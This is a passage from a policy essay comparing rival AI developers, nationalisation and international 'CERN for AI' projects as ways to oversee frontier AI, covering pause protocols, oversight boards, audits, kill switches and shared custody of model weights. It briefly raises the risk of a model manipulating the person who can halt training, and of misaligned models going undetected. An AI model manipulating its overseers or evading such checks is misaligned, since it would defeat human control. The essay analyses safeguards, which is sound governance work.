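Duplication also helps people notice mistakes. Landau wrote that in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect an error, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). For example, the Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch, and learned only when SpaceX entered the market that a launch could cost less than $100 million.

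But Landau did not think duplication was enough. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) also wanted independent experts to look for ways each plan might fail. They called this "institutionalizing disappointment". A single AI project could hire such experts, though its leaders would have to tolerate their criticism.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan explained how duplication can backfire. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One danger is that an extra component can make the whole system fail. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. A second engine cuts the chance of a crash from about 1% to 0.03%. A third makes almost no difference, and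 a fourth raises the chance to 0.04%. Similarly, an extra guard could be a terrorist, and an extra AI developer could cause a disaster of its own.

Sagan also warned that people take less care when they expect somebody else to do the job. People who feel better protected may also take greater risks. A legislature that trusted rival developers to catch each other's errors might not bother to fund a good regulator.

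Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasoning with a computer simulation of a guard force. As managers hired more guards without improving supervision, security rose at first and then fell because more of the guards were infiltrators. Neglect made this worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but Ghaffarzadegan had little real data to base it on.

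Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can also protect itself better against a traitor. With enough guards, managers can require two people to be present wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe. A government with several AI suppliers could do something similar by requiring one supplier's system to approve any dangerous action before another's can take it.

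Guards with the same employer seem more likely to neglect their duties than rival companies, which can win customers by exposing each other's faults. But the danger that an extra component will itself cause a disaster is greater with companies than with guards, since each company trains and runs powerful systems. Landau's argument therefore supports having several checkers more strongly than having several builders. Checking and building are hard to separate in AI, however, because much of the knowledge needed to check a frontier model comes from building one.

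### Can a government compete with itself?

A state could keep two AI laboratories with different methods and have each examine the other's work. The X-ray laser case suggests that this could expose technical mistakes and exaggerated claims, even in secret work. The overseer would also have two sets of results to compare. For these purposes, rivalry inside one state system could replace much of the rivalry between independent companies.

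A second laboratory would do much less to restrain the government itself. Los Alamos and Livermore could dispute whether a laser worked, but the government owned both and decided what they should build. A president who wanted a personally loyal AI could give both AI laboratories the same order and replace any director who refused. Staff who objected and moved to the other laboratory would still have the same employer.

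A government can also easily end its own competitions. The weapons laboratories held no full design competition between 1992 and 2015, because the military had asked for no fundamentally new warheads and Congress had long restricted work on them. Sandia, a third laboratory, makes the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. In the 1990s it relied on separate teams in New Mexico and California to check each other, but it later combined their work in one programme. These decisions were made for ordinary reasons, and the rivalry could fade without anyone plotting to end it.

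Some arrangements have lasted. Livermore is still open more than 70 years after it was founded, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. Laws are harder to undo than internal policies, particularly when a legislature controls the money. But a law may not protect the people who enforce it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the commission, who said he had been given no cause.

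Competition between private companies isn't permanent either. One developer could pull far ahead, or a government could take over the companies or let them merge. But a president who wanted to end the competition would have to overcome several owners with their own money, lawyers and customers, and the public would probably notice. Hadshar and Davidson point out that companies compete to survive, whereas a single project would share its AI and accept limits only as a matter of policy. Such limits would be "easier to go back on", especially for a project that had become more powerful than the institutions meant to enforce them.

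## What would nationalisation or a national project involve?

Nationalisation can mean anything from a government stake in each AI developer to a full merger of the developers, but an overseer would lose much more under some versions than others.

### What the state could control

| Form of control | What the state decides | Would several developers remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | How to vote its shares, and perhaps who sits on the board | Yes, with a part-owner in common |
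| Licensing of releases | Which models a company may offer, and to whom | Yes |
| Compulsory contracts | What a company must supply to the government, and perhaps on what terms | Yes |
| Control of computing power | Who gets enough chips to train a frontier model | Only if the state shares out the chips |
| Full ownership, merged into one project | Everything | No, except abroad |

Forms of nationalisation that keep several developers can still weaken the checks they provide on one another. A government that owned part of every developer could lose money when one exposed another's faults, as could the investors who already back several of them.

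A government could use its control of computing power to increase or reduce the number of developers. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) discusses a publicly run cloud-computing service, which supporters say would bring competition to an industry that a few firms dominate. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government might instead use the same law to claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, but the result would be close to a merger. She adds that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

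### What the Defense Production Act allows

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who wants the state to take over the AI companies, thinks the Defense Production Act can be "the lever of victory". When Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, the act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending. Seizing a company would therefore probably require a new law.

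The president can still use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first, subsidise production and collect information from industry. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The administration was still invoking it in October to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

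It is unclear how much a president could demand from an AI developer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers it well established that the government can make a company fill its orders first for a product the company already sells. The Defense Production Act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and gives the president the power to allocate goods and services on conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

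Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nearly tested the act's reach in February 2026, when he threatened to use it in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the strength of the government's case would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted the same model on different contract terms, the act's broad wording about conditions would have slightly favoured the government. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the company could have argued that this was a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government order. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

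Chips may be easier to control under the act than models. Before using the act's powers over orders and allocation, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. Computing power fits that description well, but a finished model is harder to call scarce because its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

Hegseth did not carry out his threat. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week he had instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and given the military six months to stop relying on it. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was hard to call the same technology both a supply-chain risk and essential to national defence. The Pentagon's interest as a customer had put it in conflict with a supplier that wanted to restrict dangerous uses, and it is hard to imagine that the Pentagon would have overseen those uses more strictly as the supplier's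 owner.

The Defense Production Act's power to gather information is milder than its other powers, but it is probably the most useful to an overseer. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. This gave the government comparable reports from every developer without merging them or taking any over. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

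### From "The Project" to confiscation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher whom OpenAI dismissed, made the best-known prediction of a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In the chapter "The Project", he forecast that the US government would be running some kind of AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, partly because a private company could not keep its secrets from China. He also considered it reckless to put a chief executive in command of something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, when a government at least had a tested chain of command and a constitution.

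Aschenbrenner imagined the companies joining a venture with cloud providers and the government more or less voluntarily, without the state buying them. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but those two companies compete for the Pentagon's contracts, so the comparison fits a merger badly. By December 2026 the government was much more involved in AI than when he wrote, but it had not begun to merge the developers.

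In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Despite the programme's name, the companies could all have stayed separate. Its stated aim was "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and it would have funded that race without creating an overseer.

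Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to share in both the profits and the decisions. AI companies trained their models on books, code, art and conversations that millions of other people had produced, mostly without paying or asking them. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that the public should therefore own half of the result. The bill he introduced on 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. It would also apply to newer companies once their annual AI sales reached $200 million, according to Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*

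A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not force one through if all the other shareholders objected. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

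This proposal could help an overseer compare companies, because they would stay separate and the public's representatives would sit on all their boards. The representatives could ask one company why it had skipped a precaution that another had taken. But they would also be managing an investment. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would give the government a reason to loosen rules, suppress competition and promote AI even where its use was irresponsible. Voters would have a similar conflict of interest, because holding back a profitable model could shrink their payments.

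Ackerman wants to go further and pay the owners nothing. In an October column, he complained that most people have "no visibility into the labs" and cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or are exaggerating to attract investors. In a longer version published on 2 November, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" (Ackerman, 2026). He is right that outsiders can see very little. But the DPA, the law he wants to use, gives its powers to the president for national defence, and a project run on that basis could easily become more secret. It might also embed the industry further in the security state, which Ackerman objects to.

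Both plans face legal objections. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Sanders's stock tax would break this rule. Taking the companies whole without compensation would be even harder to defend. Sanders's office estimates that a half stake in these companies is worth $7 trillion, so buying them outright at that valuation would cost about $14 trillion.

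Frontier AI developers might become much cheaper to nationalise if they fail financially. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes taking over the two companies in that case, and Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should get ownership in return for any bailout. A market crash could therefore leave a government owning an AI developer before anyone had decided how to oversee it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

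### Why critics reject a government AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He regards competition as a way to discover which ideas work, whereas under either version officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

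His argument is most persuasive against a merger, because researchers with an unpopular approach to alignment could no longer take it to a rival. It is less persuasive against the government taking a small stake in every developer. But if the government owned part of only one developer, such as OpenAI, it would have a reason to regulate competitors such as Anthropic more strictly.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan in June and warned against a government AI, as Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune*. His warning matters most if the state would control how the models behave. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for information, so a government with the only frontier model could influence what they learn about that government. A government that owned only a few shares would have much less opportunity to do this. Thierer also lists free speech among the things at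 risk.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. They also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, and she finds the analogy useful for drawing attention to that. It is less useful for explaining the harm. A nuclear weapon kills people soon after the order, whereas an AI model does damage later, when people misuse it after its public release, a step with no nuclear equivalent.

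Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the American president's power to strike first. An AI project that copied America's nuclear command would transfer authority from several chief executives to one president. The nuclear analogy is therefore a better argument for dividing authority over AI than for nationalising it.

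### What the government did in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to let it look for hacking abilities and other threats to national security. The order also set up a clearinghouse for companies to share information about software vulnerabilities. It did not require developers to get a licence, and Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed that requirement without authority from Congress. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had not yet published the framework's standards or definitions.

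The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July after the government relented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of technology rather than its use. A Biden-era rule would have brought model weights under those controls more directly, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review.

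Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). By August, the Center for American Progress considered the framework voluntary "in name only".

The state could halt a frontier model within days without owning any part of its developer. Having several developers probably made this easier, because customers who lost Anthropic's best models could turn to OpenAI or Google. With only one project, the same order would have cut off the whole country's frontier AI, including the government's own.

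But a government may be able to stop a model without being able to judge it. Rozenshtein called the order to Anthropic "standardless" and noted that it rested on contested technical facts. The order also came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was being cautious or retaliating. Amodei had asked that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted it to rely on third-party assessments and to have safeguards against political favouritism. Clear published tests would have helped both the company and anyone trying to judge the government's actions.

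The administration was also discussing becoming a part-owner. Trump said on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI later offered a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) interpreted the offer as a payment to avoid political attacks. Nobody has shown that OpenAI got anything in return, but the suspicion alone is a problem for an overseer. If the government accepted the stake and then quickly approved an OpenAI model, the public would have reason to doubt the approval.

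These stakes would not be unusual for this administration, which has acquired shares in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The American Action Forum reports that the administration used the DPA for some of these acquisitions, so the act can lead to partial public ownership even though it no longer allows requisition.

The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build a national AI platform for scientific research, makes the state a partner of AI companies. More than a dozen federal agencies have joined. In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium. Nvidia promised $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Public scientists can therefore use frontier AI without a merger, and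 they may learn how rival systems fail in ordinary work. But the programme is not a regulator, and agencies that come to depend on donated tools may hesitate to support strict action against the donors.

### Seven safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that would make a national project safer if a government did merge the developers, but takes no position on whether it should.

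**Information escalation.** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. Urgent warnings would go through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This feature also includes the formal dissent channel discussed earlier.

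**Pause protocols.** Any technical worker who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped through one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so the model could not manipulate them. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would make the final decision. This would limit the disruption from false alarms. If each of 500 workers had a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, there would be a 39% chance of at least one, but most would delay training by only an hour or so.

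The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training and before using a new model internally. To continue, its teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe enough.

Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to forbid a large training run or the internal use of a model. Most such decisions would need a supermajority. The board could not decide how to use AI for strategic purposes. Its closest model is the safety board for American nuclear weapons plants, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. Unlike that board, the AI board could issue binding decisions.

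**Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would look for gaps in the project's safety work, possibly under a special inspector general. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates them from the people who manage the risks because managers may be tempted to underestimate a danger that would delay their plans.

A **geopolitics division** would track rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup inside the project. It would be independent of the people building the AI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify hurrying. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

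Researchers outside the main project, perhaps at a national laboratory, would run a verification project to develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI. These might include controls built into AI chips. This work would need less secrecy than the main project, so other countries could join it.

Under an automated research plan, the board would limit how much authority AI systems had over AI research and how much they could speed it up. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

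### Could these features replace rivals?

| Feature | What it could replace | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Some whistleblowing, within the government | Leaders who act on reports, and legal protection for staff |
| Pause protocols | Little, though a project with no domestic rivals could pause more easily | Leaders who accept delay |
| Board | Some error-catching | Congress to create it, and a president who appoints independent experts |
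| Audit and risk monitoring | Some error-catching, and some whistleblowing if there is an inspector general | Access to evidence and protection from dismissal |
| Geopolitics division | Comparison of capabilities with other countries, but not of safety | Leaders who accept unwelcome intelligence |
| Verification project | Nothing at home, though it could help foreign overseers | Governments that allow inspections |
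| Automated research plan | Nothing | The project's willingness to obey its own limits |

Comparison between developers would be the hardest benefit to replace. Hastings-Woodhouse's own proposals depend on it. To decide how often the project should test its models, she looked at three companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI tested after every doubling of effective computing power, which takes account of better algorithms, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. She could see that OpenAI's rule was the most cautious because she had the other two to compare it with. She also modelled her audit team partly on one at Anthropic. A project that had absorbed all three companies could inherit their best practices, but it would have no rivals to learn new ones from.

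She also recommends that separate teams pursue different approaches to alignment, which would preserve some variety, though probably less than separate companies would.

The board and auditors could catch some errors that rivals would have caught, and they could examine evidence that no company would show a competitor. But they might all depend on the same safety case. Suppose a board of five needs four votes to approve a model, and each member has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe one. If the members judge independently, the board will approve an unsafe model only 3% of the time. If 20% of serious flaws don't show up in the safety case, the board will approve an unsafe model about 20% of the time, even if each member's overall error rate is still 30%. An audit team with its own access to the model would help more than more board members reading the same document.

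Independent experts might also become harder to find. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from METR and Redwood Research, partly because the project may already have absorbed many company researchers. Those organisations are small, and their experts need frontier models to study.

For whistleblowing, an inspector general is the most promising substitute, because the law lets inspectors general take complaints from staff, demand documents and report to Congress. In practice, the protection is weaker. In January 2025 Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in one night, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. If the president removed the inspector general responsible for a single AI project, its staff would have no rival employer to move to.

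Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage over competing companies. A single project could choose one set of pause thresholds without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore them. She accepts that following her rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's.

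## What would a CERN-style international project involve?

A national project would still have foreign rivals, and other governments would have no right to inspect it. An international project could include some of those rivals and let several governments oversee the work together. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", but they use the phrase for very different institutions.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

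The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre. The Simon Institute, a think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label, according to an AI-drafted reply published with the 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*.

Some of these institutions would study AI safety, and others would supply public researchers with computing power. Baldi, a computer scientist, argues that academics need a facility as ambitious as CERN because shared centres costing $10 million to $100 million would be at least 100 times too small. Neither kind of institution would change the number of frontier developers, but both could train people to check the developers' claims.

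Many European plans would create a new developer to compete with the American companies. Public AI (2025) describes a similar plan for Europe, Canada, Japan and other middle powers as an "Airbus for AI", after the European company that challenged Boeing. If such a laboratory caught up, it would add to the number of frontier developers. Only a project with the sole right to build the most advanced AI would reduce that number to one. A minister who endorses a "CERN for AI" could therefore be supporting either an additional competitor or a monopoly.

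European governments have mostly chosen public computing and new laboratories. In early December 2026, seven of them launched EFAI, a non-profit AI research laboratory, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

### How CERN works, and where the likeness fails

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. None of them could afford to rival American or Soviet physics alone, and many of their best scientists were leaving for America. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, credit CERN's success partly to its treaty, which gives it stable funding for decades, and to its independence from industry and from any one government. Governments provide most of CERN's money, though in December 2025 private donors pledged about €860 million towards a proposed new collider.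 Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing council and has one vote there, though richer members pay more.

CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to make its results public. Seifert writes in *All sounds good except when you look* that Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who campaigned for CERN, was convinced that real science had to happen without military involvement.

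Frontier AI differs from particle physics in ways that make CERN hard to copy. Nobody makes a fortune from discovering a particle, and in 1993 CERN gave away its most valuable invention, the software behind the World Wide Web. Spies who stole its collision data could do little harm with it. AI models earn their developers billions, have military uses and can be dangerous if stolen. CERN can publish almost everything, but an AI project could not undo the release of its best model's weights.

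*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that CERN can include countries that distrust one another because its work has few military implications. However, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

### Five designs compared

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposed gradually merging companies' and countries' efforts. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty. Belfield describes a partnership between America and its allies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European laboratory.

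| Design | Who may build frontier AI | Who decides | Who inspects | What happens to existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Everyone at first, later mainly the joint project | Governments, companies and the public, under voting rules still to be settled | Government security testers, outside scientists and the project's own staff | They contribute computing power and staff in stages |
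| MAGIC | Only the consortium | Member states | Members enforce a ban on everyone else | They may make only narrow AI, for particular tasks |
| Forethought | The project, and members it authorises | Member states, by share of equity | The project inspects its members; no separate body inspects the project | One or more work under contract; any may buy shares, without votes |
| Belfield | Everyone at first, later mainly the partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | A separate international agency | They join as partners or build smaller models |
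| Centre for Future Generations | Anyone | Member countries | Two independent expert boards | They carry on, and may fund the laboratory or work with it |

MAGIC is the simplest and most extreme design. The proposal deliberately leaves aside the hardest questions, which are whether governments would agree to it and how they would enforce the ban.

### Security first, then safety, then capability

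Brundage's design is mainly a sequence of steps. Companies and governments would first develop secure chips and data centres together, aiming for the highest level on RAND's security scale. Next they would pool their safety research, test one another's systems and agree on a plan for building AI more capable than people. Only then would they combine their computing power, engineers and secret methods to build it. Finally, they would share the benefits around the world, often through weaker versions of the AI.

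If the companies pooled their methods before securing them, one successful spy could obtain all of them. The companies might also build something they could not control if they pooled their methods before agreeing on a safety plan.

Brundage would have the project grow in small, matching steps so that no company has to take a large risk on its own. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a rival would do the same, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. The participants could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough of them have signed.

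He wants many people to share power over the project, even though the AI would be in one place. Some decisions might go to citizens chosen at random, partly because a country with a secret AI project could otherwise vote to slow the joint one down. He says he is very unsure what to do about military uses, and a government that wanted AI for its armed forces would probably want an answer before joining.

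### A treaty modelled on Intelsat

Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Private companies built the satellites, and members' votes depended on how much they invested. America began with about 61% of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined, and from 1973 no member could cast more than 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

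Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would have nine founders: America, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model, a threshold the project could change.

America would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained a model above the threshold without permission or attacked a member. Newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. With its 52%, America could win any ordinary vote by itself, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, which company gets the contract and how to constrain the AI's values, for example so that it is not loyal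 to one country or person.

The two-thirds rule would protect the other founders less than it seems. With 15% of the votes, they could not block a major decision without help. If companies bought the whole 23%, which carries no votes when companies hold it, America would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 68%, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. The draft treaty leaves that rule out, and America's partners would be wise to insist on it.

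The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. This would give smaller members real power, but any of the nine founders could overreact. If each independently had a 2% chance of wrongly shutting the project down in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 17%. Forethought thinks America might reject the switches and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

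The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, perhaps through a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To split a secret number between several people so that any two can recover it, a computer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the number, but one point reveals nothing about it. More complicated curves allow higher thresholds, such as six founders out of nine. This protects stored weights, but they must be unlocked to run the model, so the founders would still have to trust whoever controls the computers it runs on.

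### A partnership led by America

Belfield's model is the programme that produced the F-35 fighter jet. America led it, allies helped fund it in return for different levels of access, and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would start with a pilot project and buy more chips only if the pilot went well. CERN has grown similarly, building one accelerator after another. In Belfield's plan, governments would not ban private companies from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it, for a set period. Companies could buy those chips once the partnership had moved to the next generation. They could also adapt and sell the partnership's models.

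Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first on security. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. He expects the allied project to cut the number of frontier developers in participating countries from perhaps four to one, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power and could discourage different approaches to AI.

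### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations wants a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory's members would initially be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model. In-house teams would handle sensitive projects, and networks of universities and companies would do much of the rest.

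The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. EFAI's private commitments average €160 million a year, less than a sixtieth of the yearly average of that estimate, although EFAI also has public computing time. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new European laboratory would be two or three generations behind the leaders. In that case, the laboratory might do useful safety research without becoming a frontier developer.

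A laboratory that did catch up could help European overseers in a way the other designs would not. The EU has a law on AI but depends on foreign companies for most of its knowledge of frontier models. Its officials could learn from their own laboratory how such models fail, and could cite its practice when a company called a precaution impossible. But they might be tempted to write rules that favour the laboratory.

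### What happens to outsiders who keep building?

The four designs other than the European laboratory depend on others stopping, at least in their final stages, because a project can be careful only while nobody is about to overtake it. If a project led outsiders by seven months, the average gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, and then worked at half their speed, they would catch up in 14 months.

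Forethought proposes rewarding non-member countries that do not train large models without permission. They would receive part of the project's profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rule would lose all AI-related trade. This is a good offer for a country with little chance of building AGI, but it is less attractive to China, which might prefer to keep its own developers rather than buy a small share of a project that America controls. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

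Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high, and would rely on China's shortage of advanced chips to keep it behind. Later, the partnership could reassure China by sharing some test results and allowing inspections. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, instead want both countries to back the world's best laboratory together. That would do the most to end the race, but it would also leave no independent developers to compare the project with. Brundage hopes China would join once the project was secure, but concedes that China might instead build its own chip industry and compete.

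Members could also leave and become outsiders. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement to limit AI, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to build. With a longer notice period, an outsider might overtake a member before the member was free to respond. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require more than four months' notice. A short notice period makes a treaty easier to sign but gives members less reason to rely on one another.

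### Who would find the project's mistakes?

CERN uses more than one team to check its work. Two large groups built separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, with different designs, and both announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day in 2012. Open publication also helps, because physicists everywhere can examine a claim. In 2011 an Italian experiment called OPERA reported that neutrinos from CERN had apparently travelled faster than light. OPERA's own team then found a loose cable, and a neighbouring experiment measured the neutrinos travelling at a normal speed.

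An AI project could not publish as freely as CERN does, but it could keep two teams. Forethought's draft treaty allows the project to contract more than one company, so members could insist on two, perhaps answering to different governments. That would address one weakness of the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore, which was that both labs had the same owner. Using two companies would also cost more and bring back some of the race between developers.

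Brundage's sequence would keep rival companies scrutinising one another the longest, because they would attack one another's models before merging their efforts. Outside scientists could then study the project's AI without being able to copy it. Brundage also wants staff to be able to disprove any false claim by their leaders quickly. But he suggests dividing up the secret methods so that no single leak exposes them all, and staff who know only their own part may not recognise a false claim about another. He accepts that dividing the methods too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

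Involving several governments gives an international project an advantage over a national one. British or Japanese officials would not owe their jobs to an American president, and they could bring their own specialists. But under Belfield's plan, America would notify and consult its allies without giving them a vote, so they might see only what it chose to show them. Britain and Canada helped with the Manhattan Project, and after the war America denied them the bomb. Belfield argues that modern allies could do better because they could withdraw their money and chips. He also proposes that a separate agency inspect the partnership.

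*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, as a precedent for governing such a project. These laboratories have strict rules for containing accidents, but the rules can fail without anyone noticing. In December 2003, a scientist caught SARS in a Level 4 laboratory in Taiwan and flew to Singapore and back before anyone knew. Doctors had a test for the virus, but an AI project might have no equivalent test for a misaligned model.

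### Why would the leading country join?

America already has the leading developers, so it would give up some control by joining. Belfield's first argument for joining anyway is the expense, since he expected frontier computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. That argument is less persuasive now that OpenAI alone is worth about $850 billion, judging by the stake it offered the government, and can raise huge sums from investors.

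The chip supply is a stronger reason. The Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine that advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Countries that control parts of this supply could threaten to cut America off or to build a rival project. But Belfield doubts that East Asian allies would go that far, because they depend on America for their defence. Forethought describes many such threats as "far outside the current realm of likelihood". The threats would be more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and could leave them powerless, but Forethought's author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as merely very important, like electricity. The author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing the note.

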